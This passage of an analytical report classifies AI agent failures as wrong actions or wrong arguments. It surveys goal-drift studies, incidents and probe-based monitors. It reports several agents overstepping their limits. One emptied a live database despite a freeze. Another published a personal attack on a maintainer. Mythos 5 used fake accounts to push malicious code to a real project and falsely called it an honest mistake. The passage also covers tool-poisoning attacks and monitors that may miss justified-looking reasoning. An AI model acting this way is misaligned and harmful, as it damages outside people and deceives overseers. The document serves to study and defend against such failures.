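### Whether a language model has one goal to correct

The maze network responded to a change in a single number, but a language model may be harder to redirect. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids written out as text. A small classifier trained on the model's internal activity located the goal to within about two squares on average. The researchers then replaced that activity with activity from a grid where the goal or the agent was elsewhere, but this changed the model's moves only when they replaced it in every layer at once.

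The same agent was drawn to objects that had nothing to do with its task. When a grid contained a key but no door, the agent picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its inefficient moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. This resembles the mouse that collected too many keys, but nobody knows which part of the model's training caused the behavior.

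A language model's goal also depends on what is in its context. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told agents to maximize the profits of a simulated investment fund while other messages urged them to cut emissions. Recent models kept to the profit goal for all 30 steps. Several abandoned it, however, when they took over from a weaker model that had already drifted. In another test, the researchers changed the goal in the system prompt from profit to emissions halfway through a run. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. Training didn't cause these errors the way it caused the CoinRun agent's, but they show that replacing the written goal doesn't always replace the goal the agent pursues.

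Even small agents may be better described by a set of preferences than by a single `g`. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 maze agents to reach objects of particular colours and shapes, then gave each agent new pairs of objects to choose between. One score per object for each agent predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.7% of held-out pairs. Agents trained on a second object still valued features of the first, so correcting a goal with new training may leave part of the old one in place.

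### What tests on shifted tasks can catch

As long as `g` and `g′` require the same actions, every tool call the agent makes is correct, so a reviewer who compared each tool name and argument with a perfect reference would find no error. To expose the wrong goal, a tester needs a situation in which the two goals require different actions.

Such situations may be too rare for ordinary sampling to find. If one invoice in 1,000 is a forgery, a random sample of 200 payments has an 82% chance of containing none. A tester who adds 20 forged invoices will find out at once whether the agent pays them. Checking individual calls after deployment can also miss a forgery if the checker only compares the payment with the invoice, because the two will match.

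The best tests change only the feature that might have misled the agent. *Spurious Tool Use* compares how often an agent calls a tool with and without the tag, on tasks that don't need the tool. This reveals unnecessary calls that a score based on final answers can miss, since an unnecessary search often doesn't harm the answer.

An agent may score low on a shifted task because it got lost, rather than because it has the wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) therefore also measures how well agents achieve the suspected substitute goal. In its version of the keys game, agents can reach at most three chests on the levels that separate the two goals, so an agent carrying more than three keys is probably collecting them for their own sake.

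Shifted tests can also reveal omissions that don't appear in any single call. In one of Menon and colleagues' experiments, agents had to switch from reducing emissions to making a profit. After taking over from a weaker model, most correctly put each new budget into profitable stocks but never sold the environmental stocks they already held. Only the whole portfolio showed that they were still partly serving the old goal.

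Goal misgeneralization is hard to test for mainly because the tester has to guess what the agent might have learned instead of the intended goal. In CoinRun, the agent's wrong goal went unnoticed across thousands of varied levels until someone moved the coin. Barzdukas and colleagues built a model whose behaviour depended on the year in its prompt. After training on tasks from 2025, it still underperformed on tasks from 2026 and 2027, and a developer can't collect real tasks from future years to test for this.

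Repairs also need to be tested on questions that differ from the retraining data. Mishra and colleagues retrained their biased models on questions with shuffled answer options, which brought some of them close to normal on mathematics. But on a set of 50 questions from other subjects, two of the three retrained copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose A about 84% of the time.

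## What reported incidents show

We know from experiments which errors agents can make, and from incidents some of the errors that have caused or nearly caused damage. To classify an incident, we need to know what task someone authorized, what call the agent made, and which part of that call first departed from the task. Many of these agents worked through a shell, so we classify the incidents below by the agent's decision instead of by tool name.

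### Lost databases and files

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs code. By his account, he had told the agent to freeze all changes, but it ran a command that emptied the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. This was a wrong action because the freeze ruled out changes to any database. The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't recover the data, but he did. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized and promised to keep development databases separate from live ones. That separation would have saved the data, but blocking the command would have required software that enforced the freeze.

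The same month, Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, asked Google's command-line agent, Gemini CLI, to move some files into a new folder. Gupta concluded afterwards that the command to create the folder had failed and that the agent had carried on as if it had worked. On Windows, moving a file to a folder that doesn't exist can rename the file instead, so each file took the same name and overwrote the one before. The agent's wrong action was to move files when it should have tried again to create the folder. Someone who saw only the move commands would instead record a wrong argument, a destination that didn't exist. The agent could have caught the problem by listing the new folder first.

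A clearer case of a wrong argument occurred in late 2025 in Antigravity, Google's software for programming with agents. A user wanted to clear a project's cache, temporary files that a program can rebuild. The agent ran its delete command on the whole D: drive instead of the cache folder. Deleting was the right action and only the path was wrong, so a rule confining deletions to the project's folder would have blocked the command.

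Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, reports a similar mix-up from July 2026, when Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for the test database and destroyed it. Backups restored only part of the data. If the developer's task involved wiping or rebuilding the test database, the agent chose the right operation but ran it on the wrong database. If it didn't, destroying either database would have been a wrong action. Antipov presents the case as a warning against giving an agent unlimited permissions. A password that opened only the test database would have prevented the loss in either case.

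Lemkin and this developer both lost a live database. Lemkin's agent broke a freeze, while the developer's agent probably confused two names, so it's impossible to tell from the damage alone which error an agent made.

### A public attack on a maintainer

In a 2026 case that Anthropic describes, an autonomous agent known as MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. A maintainer rejected it. The agent then published a personal attack on the maintainer to pressure him into reversing the decision.

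This is the simplest case to classify. Contributing code doesn't call for attacking the reviewer, and no change to the article's wording or recipient would have made the attack part of the task. Nobody needed to plant an instruction, because the rejection itself was an obstacle for the agent to remove. We can't tell from the published article how far the owner's instructions encouraged this behaviour. A person who had to approve each publication would have seen the problem at once.

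### Malicious code sent to a real project

AISI's July 2026 test of Claude Mythos 5 is much better documented. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a comparison of two simulated computer networks, in which seven models made 122 attempts at a security challenge. Each agent's assigned task was to break into the network and retrieve a protected piece of data. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access to download tools and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests.

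In the worst run, Mythos 5 first tried permitted routes and failed. It noticed that a machine on the test network contacted GitHub, a site where developers share code, and looked for a project whose software the machine might be downloading. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* that the project it chose belonged to developers with no link to the test. The agent evaded GitHub's sign-up checks, proposed a change containing malicious code, and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer to approve it.

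An outside developer examined the code and warned that it was malicious. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the agent said the problem was an honest mistake and pretended to fix it while trying to add the malicious code again. The maintainer never approved the change, and AISI (2026) found that the incident caused no real-world harm. The test itself was not being monitored, and AISI discovered the incident only because general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic leaving the test system.

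AISI counted 19 out-of-scope actions in ten of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 acted out of scope in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. In other runs, agents attempted prompt injection by planting instructions for AI systems that review code. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

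In some runs, the instructions also mistakenly put the network needed for the intended solution off limits, which made the challenge very difficult or impossible to solve within the rules. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in seven of ten such runs. Those attempts were correct for the task AISI meant to set, even though the agent ignored a limit in its instructions. The faulty instructions can't fully explain the attacks on outsiders, because AISI found similar behaviour in some runs where the agent had what it needed to solve the challenge properly.

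### Testing the wrong-target explanation

Since the task was to attack computers, one could describe the incident as `attack(target)` with the wrong target. On this reading, Mythos 5 did the kind of thing AISI had asked for but mistook a real maintainer for a character in the exercise. It did call the people it was attacking "personas" in its reasoning.

If a mistaken belief about the target caused the attack, correcting the belief should stop it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this for AISI by replaying the incident with simulated tools, so nothing the agent did reached the internet. On a long task, an agent periodically summarizes its history and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral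 ones, and added up to 16 corrections. Among other things, they told the agent that the attack would affect real people, that the maintainers were outside the authorized targets, and that nothing on the test network used the project's software, so the attack wouldn't help solve the challenge.

Researchers ran 25 replays at each of nine levels, from no corrections to all 16, and let each replay continue for up to 50 turns. The corrections didn't lower the attack rate. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every replay. But when the researchers questioned it directly, it needed only about four corrections to answer, more often than not, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope.

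A direct prohibition worked much better. When Järviniemi and colleagues added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the 16 corrections, Mythos 5 continued in only three of 25 replays. An agent that had merely mistaken its target should have stopped once the summary identified the target correctly, but Mythos 5 usually stopped only when the action was explicitly banned.

The model's stated beliefs also seemed to follow its actions. In the replays with all 16 corrections, the researchers asked it about the maintainer after every turn. The longer the attack lasted, the more often it answered that the maintainer was simulated. New evidence probably didn't cause this shift. Another model reviewed what the agent's tools had returned and found evidence against a link between the maintainer and the test in 18 of the 25 replays. It found evidence for a link in only one.

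Many of the agent's reasons were plainly invalid. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, even though human developers often use such files too. Another was the circular argument that the exercise must have a solution, so the maintainer must be part of it. All the invalid reasons that Järviniemi and colleagues found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training had favoured completing tasks, but could not confirm this because they had no access to the training process.

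Because the replays begin when the agent was about to submit the code, they don't rule out a mistaken target at the start. The corrected summary still listed the attack among the agent's next steps, so the agent may partly have been following an inherited plan, like the agents in Menon and colleagues' experiments that took over from one that had drifted. XenoSpectrum also reports that recognizing harm early reduced attacks, but that attacks almost never stopped once they had begun. A false belief may have contributed to the choice of project, but it can't explain why the attack continued after the belief was corrected in the summary, so the continued attack is better classed as a wrong action.

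Mythos 5 did something similar in an earlier challenge, where the wrong-target explanation is more plausible. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public registry of Python software. Anthropic describes four incidents in tests built by one outside partner, in which the instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, although a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. The evaluators supplied the false premise in these tests, whereas AISI had enabled internet access on purpose. But Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic, too, found Mythos 5's reasoning biased towards treating real targets as simulated, so the false premise may not be the whole explanation.

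### What other models did

Six of the seven models in the main comparison, including Mythos 5, often continued the replayed attack in conditions where they identified it, when asked, as harmful to real people. The result depends somewhat on the question. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all from Anthropic, showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour.

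The researchers wrote 100 new simulated scenarios to see whether the incident was a one-off. In each, an agent starts with a security challenge and a history of failed attempts. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four models did so in 1% of runs or fewer.

A low rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model treated the attack as forbidden. GPT-5.5 never delivered malicious code, but it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning, as did Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 when they stopped short. Those obstacles may not be there next time. Opus 5 and several newer models more often reasoned that the attack was harmful or out of scope.

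Anthropic suggests that improved training may have helped its newer models do better, but AISI can't rule out that they behaved well because they suspected their behaviour was being tested. They mentioned this suspicion in their reasoning far more often than Mythos 5 did. The high rate for GPT-6 Astra is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it stated that its tool results were fabricated.

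The most reliable protection would have been to limit the network to approved addresses. The agent then could not have reached the maintainer, whatever it believed and whether its error lay in the target or in the action. AISI has since adopted tighter network controls and live monitoring. A monitor that relies on the agent's written reasoning may still miss such cases. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic concluded that its monitor would probably have missed one of the company's incidents because the agent's reasoning justified what it did.

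### Why incidents can't give error rates

People report incidents because something went badly wrong, so a collection of reports can't show how often agents make each error. Suppose agents make 1,000 wrong-argument errors and 100 wrong-action errors, and 1% of the first and 20% of the second cause damage that someone reports. The reports will then include 10 wrong arguments and 20 wrong actions, so wrong actions will look twice as common when they are actually a tenth as common. These percentages are invented, and the real ones could be very different. Some bias of this kind is likely, though, because people notice an emptied database but may overlook a slightly wrong payment.

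*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, published by Cyera, which sells data security, collects 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. This sample is much larger, but it leaves out the calls that went well. AISI's ten runs out of 122 give a rate, though only for a difficult hacking challenge with open internet access and safety filters switched off. Anthropic also searched its records for cases like its four known incidents. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed them and found no others of similar or worse severity. That suggests such severe cases are rare in the records searched, but the scan wasn't looking for minor wrong values, so it doesn't show how common those are.

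The headline facts of an incident are often not enough to determine whether an agent chose the wrong action or gave the right action the wrong arguments. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent with access to a production server. Distinguishing a wrong path from a wrong action requires knowing whether the user had asked for a deletion, and readers can't infer this from the number of lost files.

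Accounts can also conflict about who was responsible. In April 2026, PocketOS lost three months of customer data in nine seconds to an agent running a Claude Opus model in Cursor, a programming tool. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, blamed the tool and the model, while many people online blamed him (Baba Aissa, 2026, *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »*). *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) incorrectly describes Cursor as operated by Anthropic, which supplied only the model. Who is to blame is a separate question from how to classify the failure, since carelessly granted access and a faulty call can both contribute to the same loss.

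Many reports rely on the agent's explanation of its own actions. Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked", and Opus 5 accepted blame for the lost database. Both statements came after the event and may not describe what caused the action. In the AISI replays, Mythos 5's answers about its target changed as the attack went on and often didn't match its behaviour. Even a reasoning log may be unreliable if it is only a summary. Depending on the model, 15% to 45% of the summarized logs contained refusals to continue, which Järviniemi and colleagues attribute to the model that wrote the summaries rather than to the agent.

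### The seven cases compared

Where a report leaves the authorized task unclear, the table gives the most likely one.

| Incident | Authorized task | Call made | First wrong element | Likely source | Check that would have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, 2025 | Build an app, with changes frozen | Emptied the live database | Action | Plain mistake | A freeze enforced by software |
| Gemini CLI, 2025 | Move files to a new folder | Moved them before the folder existed | Action | Unnoticed failed command | Listing the folder first |
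| Antigravity, 2025 | Clear a project's cache | Deleted the contents of a drive | Argument (path) | Plain mistake | Deletions confined to the project |
| Claude Opus 5, 2026 | Change a test database | Destroyed the production database | Argument (database) | Confused environments | Access to the test database only |
| MJ Rathbun, 2026 | Contribute code | Published an attack on a maintainer | Action | Pressing for acceptance of its code | Approval before publishing |
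| Mythos 5 and PyPI, 2026 | Solve a simulated security challenge | Uploaded a malicious package | Target or action, unclear | False description of the setting, biased reasoning | No connection to the internet |
| Mythos 5 and GitHub, 2026 | Solve a simulated security challenge | Submitted malicious code to a real project | Action, possibly after a mistaken target | Biased reasoning, faulty instructions in some runs | A network limited to approved addresses |

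## Detecting the two errors from inside the model

Whoever runs the model can inspect the numbers it computes while producing a tool call, in addition to reading the agent's log and explanations. If wrong actions and wrong arguments affected those numbers differently, a monitor could stop a bad call before it ran and identify whether to check the tool or its arguments. Researchers have found signs of both errors in these numbers, but the main studies haven't compared choosing the wrong tool with entering the wrong value under the same conditions.

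### Probes and perplexity

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer of the model computes a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier trained on these numbers. To build one, researchers collect calls they have already marked right or wrong, record the hidden state `z` at a chosen point in each, and fit a list of weights `w` and a constant `b` so that

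`P(wrong) = σ(w · z + b)`

is high for wrong calls and low for right ones. The function `σ` turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The model itself doesn't change.

A simpler monitor uses the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens it wrote. For a prompt `x` and a call of `T` tokens, `y_1` to `y_T`, the perplexity is

`PPL = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log P(y_t | x, earlier tokens))`

Perplexity is 1 if the model was certain of every token, and it rises with doubt. Because it averages over the whole call, it can hide doubt about a single value. Suppose the call that pays the plumber has 20 tokens, and the model is certain of all but the amount, to which it gives a probability of 50%. The perplexity is 1.035. If the model is instead certain of the amount but gives 70% to each of three tokens in the memo, the perplexity is 1.055. The second call has the higher perplexity, although only the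 first is likely to send the wrong sum.

### Probes trained on all errors together

*The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, with 1 billion to 70 billion weights, on 750 requests from the Berkeley leaderboard. The leaderboard's program compared each call with a reference and put it in one of seven classes. The table shows the results for one of the largest models.

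| Class | Kind of error | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | None | 89.5% |
| Wrong value | Argument | 4.8% |
| Wrong data type | Argument | 2.7% |
| Missing parameter | Argument | 0% |
| Unnecessary call | Action | 0.7% |
| Invented tool or parameter name | Either | 0.4% |
| Unreadable output | Neither | 2.0% |

The probes used the hidden state at the last token of the call and did not distinguish among the six kinds of error. Yeats and colleagues left out the models that made the most errors and found an AUROC above 0.80 for most of the rest at most layers. The middle and later layers worked best, and probes on the 70-billion-parameter models scored about 0.06 higher than probes on models with about 8 billion. The AUROC for perplexity averaged 0.80 on the large models and 0.62 on the small ones.

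A probe with an AUROC above 0.80 can still raise many false alarms. When set to catch 90% of errors, the probes also flagged about 34% of the large models' correct calls and 50% to 60% of the small models' correct calls. If a large model makes 1,000 calls and 100 are wrong, a probe at this setting catches 90 of the errors but also flags about 306 correct calls, so more than three-quarters of its alarms are false.

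These results provide little evidence about wrong actions. One class combines invented tool names with invented parameter names, and no class isolates the choice of a real but wrong tool. Only 200 of the 750 requests gave the model several tools to choose from. Unnecessary calls are clearly wrong actions, but Llama-3.3-70B made only about five of them, compared with about 36 calls with a wrong value.

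The evidence on wrong values is better. Yeats and colleagues trained probes to detect only this error in five small models, using 35,781 requests from Glaive, a public set of tool-use conversations. The AUROC was between 0.92 and 0.98, slightly below that of probes trained on all errors. But when they trained a probe on one set of requests and tested it on the other, the AUROC peaked at about 0.70 to 0.75. So part of what the probes learned was specific to the requests they were trained on.

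The mix of errors may also affect the score. Probes reached 0.90 to 0.95 on Llama-3.1-8B but only 0.72 to 0.83 on Hermes-3, a model trained for tool use from the same base. Values of the wrong data type may be easier to recognize than plausible wrong values, and they appeared in 37% of Llama's calls, compared with 5% of Hermes-3's.

The earlier study *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection* (Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) has the same gap. It defines five types of error, including an unsuitable tool and an invalid argument, but trains its detector on a single right-or-wrong label. The detector uses the model's final-layer representations at the tool name, across the arguments and at the end of the call. Healy and colleagues say the detector is particularly good at finding both bad parameters and unsuitable tools, but they report no separate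 results for either.

Overall, Healy and colleagues' detector caught 53% of the wrong calls by GPT-OSS-20B, 61% of those by Llama-3.1-8B and 62% of those by Qwen-7B. It classified 74% of all Qwen calls correctly, but a detector that never raised an alarm would have been right 83% of the time, because most calls were correct. Healy and colleagues also tried asking the agent the same question three times and checking whether its calls agreed. This method was about 94% to 95% accurate on all three models, with almost no false alarms, but it requires running the model repeatedly. It would also miss any mistake the agent made all three times.

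### Changing the tool but not the value

A probe shows that a hidden state contains information, but not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers can change the hidden state and see whether the tool call changes. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for the choice of tool.

They took two or three example requests for each tool and recorded the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers. The average of these is the tool vector. If `v_a` and `v_b` are the vectors for tools a and b, then adding a multiple of their difference to the hidden state,

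`h ← h + α(v_b − v_a)`

should push the model from tool a towards tool b. With `α` set to 0.7, they tried all 210 ordered pairs of 15 tools on requests they hadn't used to build the vectors. Across eight models, the call named the target tool in 56% to 78% of pairs. Without the change, it did so in at most 1%.

Many of the failures came from the tools' names. Four tools, including `get_weather` and `get_news`, begin with the same token. A change at the last layer directly affects only the first token the model writes, so it can't turn one of these names into another. That limits the method to 165 of the 210 pairs, and the three strongest models switched at least 161.

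At the last layer, steering may only make the first token of the target tool's name more likely. Wu and colleagues therefore compared steering, in three models, with a change designed only to raise the score of that name. In the middle layers, the tool vectors switched more calls than this change did, which suggests that they capture part of the choice of tool before the model starts to form the name.

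After a successful switch, some models also changed the arguments to suit the new tool. When Gemma 3 4B was asked to set an alarm for 7am and steered to the stock-price tool, it entered "AAPL", Apple's stock symbol, which the user hadn't mentioned. This is probably because the model writes the call from left to right, so it chooses the arguments given the tool name it has already written. That choice is the factor `P(a | f, history)` in the definition of an agent's policy. Wu and colleagues also wrote the new tool's name into the answer themselves, without changing any hidden state. Gemma's arguments fitted the new tool's schema in 70% of 30 pairs both with this method and with steering, which supports the explanation.

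They couldn't control arguments the same way. Keeping the tool the same, they tried to change "Tokyo" to "Paris" in calls by Gemma 3 4B, but the argument values stayed the same in all 30 trials. The model can copy the city directly from the request, which was still in its context. But they tested only one model and changed its hidden state only at the end of the prompt, not where it writes the city, so the result doesn't rule out steering argument values.

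### Predicting the choice of a wrong tool

Tool vectors can also help detect doubtful choices before the model writes anything. Wu and colleagues measured how similar a request's hidden state was to each tool vector, then took the gap between the two highest similarities. A small gap means the hidden state is almost equally similar to two tool vectors. On the Berkeley leaderboard, this gap predicted wrong tool choices with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.79 in three models.

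Most of that apparent success came from the design of the test. Some tools had no other example requests, so their vectors came from written descriptions. Nearly all the errors occurred on lists where at least two tools had examples. Predicting errors only from whether a list was of this kind gave an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.75, without looking inside the model. Within those lists, the gap's AUROC was only 0.51 to 0.63. Each model also made just 10 to 19 errors.

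MetaTool, a benchmark with ten similar tools per request, is a better test because every tool has example requests and each model got between 252 and 284 of the 995 calls wrong. The table compares the gap with two other signals. One is the difference in probability between the first tokens of the two most likely tool names. The other uses a separate language model to compare the request with the tools' descriptions, so it needs no access to the agent's model.

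| AUROC for wrong tools | Tool-vector gap | First-token difference | Request text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.74 |

The hidden state therefore gave no consistent advantage over signals that take less compute. Reading the gap slightly later, as the model began its answer, raised Qwen's score to 0.83, but Wu and colleagues chose that point after seeing the results. The signal also didn't help correct errors. When Wu and colleagues took the most doubtful calls on the Berkeley leaderboard and replaced the chosen tool with the one whose vector was closest, accuracy fell in every model.

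### Whether to call and what to write

*A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (Ke, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest comparison of the two errors. The researchers let six models make their own mistakes and trained separate probes for needless calls, missing calls and wrong arguments. The probes read neurons, the individual units inside a model's layers, instead of whole hidden states.

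| Failure | When it can be read | AUROC | Neurons needed | Steering changed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needless call | Before the answer | 0.91–1.00 | 2–16 | Yes |
| Missing call | Before the answer | 0.90–1.00 | 1–2 | Yes |
| Wrong argument | From the written call | 0.86–0.90 | About 128 | No |

The signals for the first two failures, both wrong actions, were strongest in the later layers of Qwen3-4B, while the signal for wrong arguments was about equally strong at every depth. Steering could increase or reduce the number of tool calls, but it didn't make arguments more or less accurate. When no tool was available, Qwen3-4B still tried to call one 53% of the time, and steering could lower this rate to zero or raise it to 89%.

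Ke and colleagues used these results to build a controller that steers the model only when a probe predicts a needless or missing call. Averaged over the six models, it cut needless calls from 13.1% to 2.6% and raised the share of correct calls on requests that needed a tool from 68.9% to 83.1%. It can only flag possible argument errors after the model has written the call, so other software has to block the call or ask for another attempt.

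The AUROC figures exaggerate the difference between the two failures. For needless and missing calls, Ke and colleagues kept only requests on which a model erred in all eight attempts or in none, which removed the borderline cases, but they judged arguments one attempt at a time. The study also covers only whether the model should call a tool, not which of several useful tools it should choose.

A monitor's performance also depends on when it reads the model. When Qwen3-4B wrote out its reasoning before answering, the probe for needless calls worked poorly at the end of the prompt and much better at the end of the reasoning. A monitor that reads the model only at the end of the prompt could miss a wrong action that the model chooses later.

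A model may represent the right decision but not act on it. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave four models arithmetic and factual questions. They counted a tool as necessary if the model got a question wrong at least once in ten attempts without it. By this standard, the models called a tool unnecessarily or failed to call a necessary one on 27% to 54% of arithmetic questions and 31% to 42% of factual ones.

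Cheng and colleagues trained one probe to predict whether the model needed a tool and another to predict whether it would call one. In the late layers, at the last token before the answer, the two probes' weights were nearly perpendicular, so the signals were largely separate. In most of the wrong decisions, the first probe indicated the right decision but the model did the opposite. A monitor could flag cases where the two signals disagree, although the signal for need was weaker on factual questions than on arithmetic.

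### Tracing a call back to a poisoned description

MindGuard, built by Wang and colleagues, detects attacks rather than ordinary mistakes. It targets tool poisoning, in which an attacker registers a tool whose description contains a hidden instruction. The agent reads all the descriptions before choosing a tool, so the attack can succeed even if the agent never calls the poisoned tool.

Wang and colleagues distinguish two types of attack, which correspond to wrong actions and wrong arguments. In an example of a wrong action, a user asks for a new folder, but a poisoned description leads the agent to read a file containing a secret login key. In an example of a wrong argument, the agent sends the user's email to the attacker's address.

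MindGuard uses the model's attention, a set of numbers showing how strongly each token the model writes draws on each earlier token. It turns these into a graph. The starting points are the user's request, each tool's description and the results of earlier calls. The end points are the name of the tool the agent chose and the arguments it wrote. The strength `w` of each link is the sum of the squared attention scores between the two pieces of text, after MindGuard removes tokens that attract attention whatever they mean. For each tool the agent did not call, it then computes

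`ratio = w(that tool's description) / (w(user's request) + w(called tool's description))`

separately for the tool name and the arguments. Suppose the links to the arguments have strengths of 0.6 from an unused tool, 0.3 from the request and 0.1 from the tool being called. The ratio is 1.5, which is above any threshold that Wang and colleagues tested, so MindGuard would raise an alarm and name the unused tool as the source.

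MindGuard was tested on five models, two of them both with and without written reasoning. Its average precision, which measures how well it ranks attacks above normal calls, was 94% to 99% when the normal calls came from contexts without poisoned descriptions, and 82% to 98% when those contexts contained a poisoned description that the agent had ignored. When MindGuard caught an attack, it identified the right source at least 95% of the time. These results combine both types of attack, so they don't show whether altered arguments are harder to detect.

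Two examples suggest that a wrong argument can produce a lower ratio than a wrong action. The ratio was 0.51 when an instruction in a description led the agent to delete an email before marking it as read, and 0.38 when one led it to add 25 to the longitude of a driving destination. A threshold of 0.5 would catch the deletion but miss the altered longitude. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would catch both, but would raise the false alarm rate on clean calls from 1.9% to 8.2% for that model. Wang and colleagues chose both examples because they were subtle, so they don't establish a general difference.

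Better evidence for treating the tool name and arguments separately comes from a test by Wang and colleagues. When they merged the two into one end point, average precision on Qwen3-8B fell by 7%. They explain that copying an argument produces strong, concentrated attention, which can mask the weaker, more scattered attention that choosing a tool produces.

### One signal of error or two

A model might have one general signal that something is wrong with a tool call, or separate signals for a wrong action and a wrong argument. Yeats and colleagues favour a general signal. They trained probes on wrong values, missing parameters and unreadable output, tested them on unnecessary calls, invented names and wrong data types, and then swapped the two groups. For many models, the probes had an AUROC above 0.75 in both directions, and they did best on the large models.

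But in the four largest models, wrong data types made up 71% to 94% of the errors in the second group, so the probes had mostly learned from one kind of wrong argument and then detected another. This is evidence of a general signal for wrong arguments, which is useful to a monitor that can't anticipate every way a value might be wrong. It doesn't show whether probes transfer between arguments and actions, because wrong actions were almost untested.

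The findings of Ke and colleagues suggest that the two failures have separate signals, though some of the findings are stronger evidence than others. In part of Qwen3-4B, the 200 most active neurons for each failure did not overlap. Yet randomly chosen neurons detected the failures almost as well, so the lack of overlap may show only that the information is spread widely enough for many different sets of neurons to reveal it. The different depths and the effects of steering are harder to explain with a single signal. Wu and colleagues likewise changed the tool but not the value, although neither study intervened at the token where the model writes a value.

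Both views could be partly right. A model may settle whether to call a tool before it writes anything, and a more general sign of error may appear once the call is complete. Researchers could test this by training one probe only on calls to real but wrong tools and another only on wrong argument values, using the same model and the same token. If each probe detected the other's errors, the two errors would share a signal. Researchers could also compare the directions of the probes' weights, as Cheng and colleagues did for needing a tool and calling one. Until then, it makes sense to check the choice of action before the model writes the call and the arguments afterward.

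### Why a deceived model can look normal

All these probes learned from cases where the model made a mistake with the information it had, but a deceived agent may make no such mistake. If an attacker changes the plumber's invoice from $120 to $1,200, an agent that pays $1,200 has copied the amount correctly.

No probe could detect the error if the agent's context is exactly the same as in a correct run. Suppose the plumber really charged $1,200 in one run, while an attacker changed the figure to $1,200 in the other, and the text is otherwise identical. A model's hidden states depend only on its context and its fixed weights, so if it writes the same call in both runs, its hidden states are also the same, and any probe must give both calls the same score. Perplexity and text filters have the same limit.

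The model can show a sign of error only if the context contains a clue. In the refund case described earlier, the agent's context included both the order record and the buyer's false claim, and its hidden states might reflect the conflict. But if the model treated the claim as certain, its hidden states might show no more uncertainty than if it had read a true record.

MindGuard looks for influence from the wrong source, so it doesn't depend on the model being uncertain. But its ratio covers only the descriptions of tools the agent didn't call. The false invoice and the buyer's claim reach the agent through the results of earlier calls, which the graph includes but the ratio leaves out. Adding those results to the ratio wouldn't solve the problem, since a correct payment also has to take its amount from an email. The detector would have to identify which email had the authority to set that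 amount.

None of the four probe studies of tool-call errors tested planted text. Researchers could test it by recording hidden states in the refund cases and training a probe to separate calls with the official amount from calls with the false one. They would then have to test the probe on new kinds of false claim, because a probe that had only learned to recognize the attacker's wording would be another text filter.

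## Rules that restrict tools and rules that restrict values

When an agent reads a forged invoice for $1,200, the model's internal state may not show that the amount is false. Software outside the model can still refuse the payment, because every request passes through it before a tool runs. Its rules range from a list of allowed tools to checks against a record of where each value came from.

### Allowed tools and fixed plans

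The coarsest rule is an allowlist, which names the tools an agent may use for a task. *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to buy a smart watch. An attacker has planted a product review containing an instruction to change the password on the user's shopping account. Buying a watch never requires the password-change tool, so an allowlist that omits it stops the attack regardless of how the instruction is worded.

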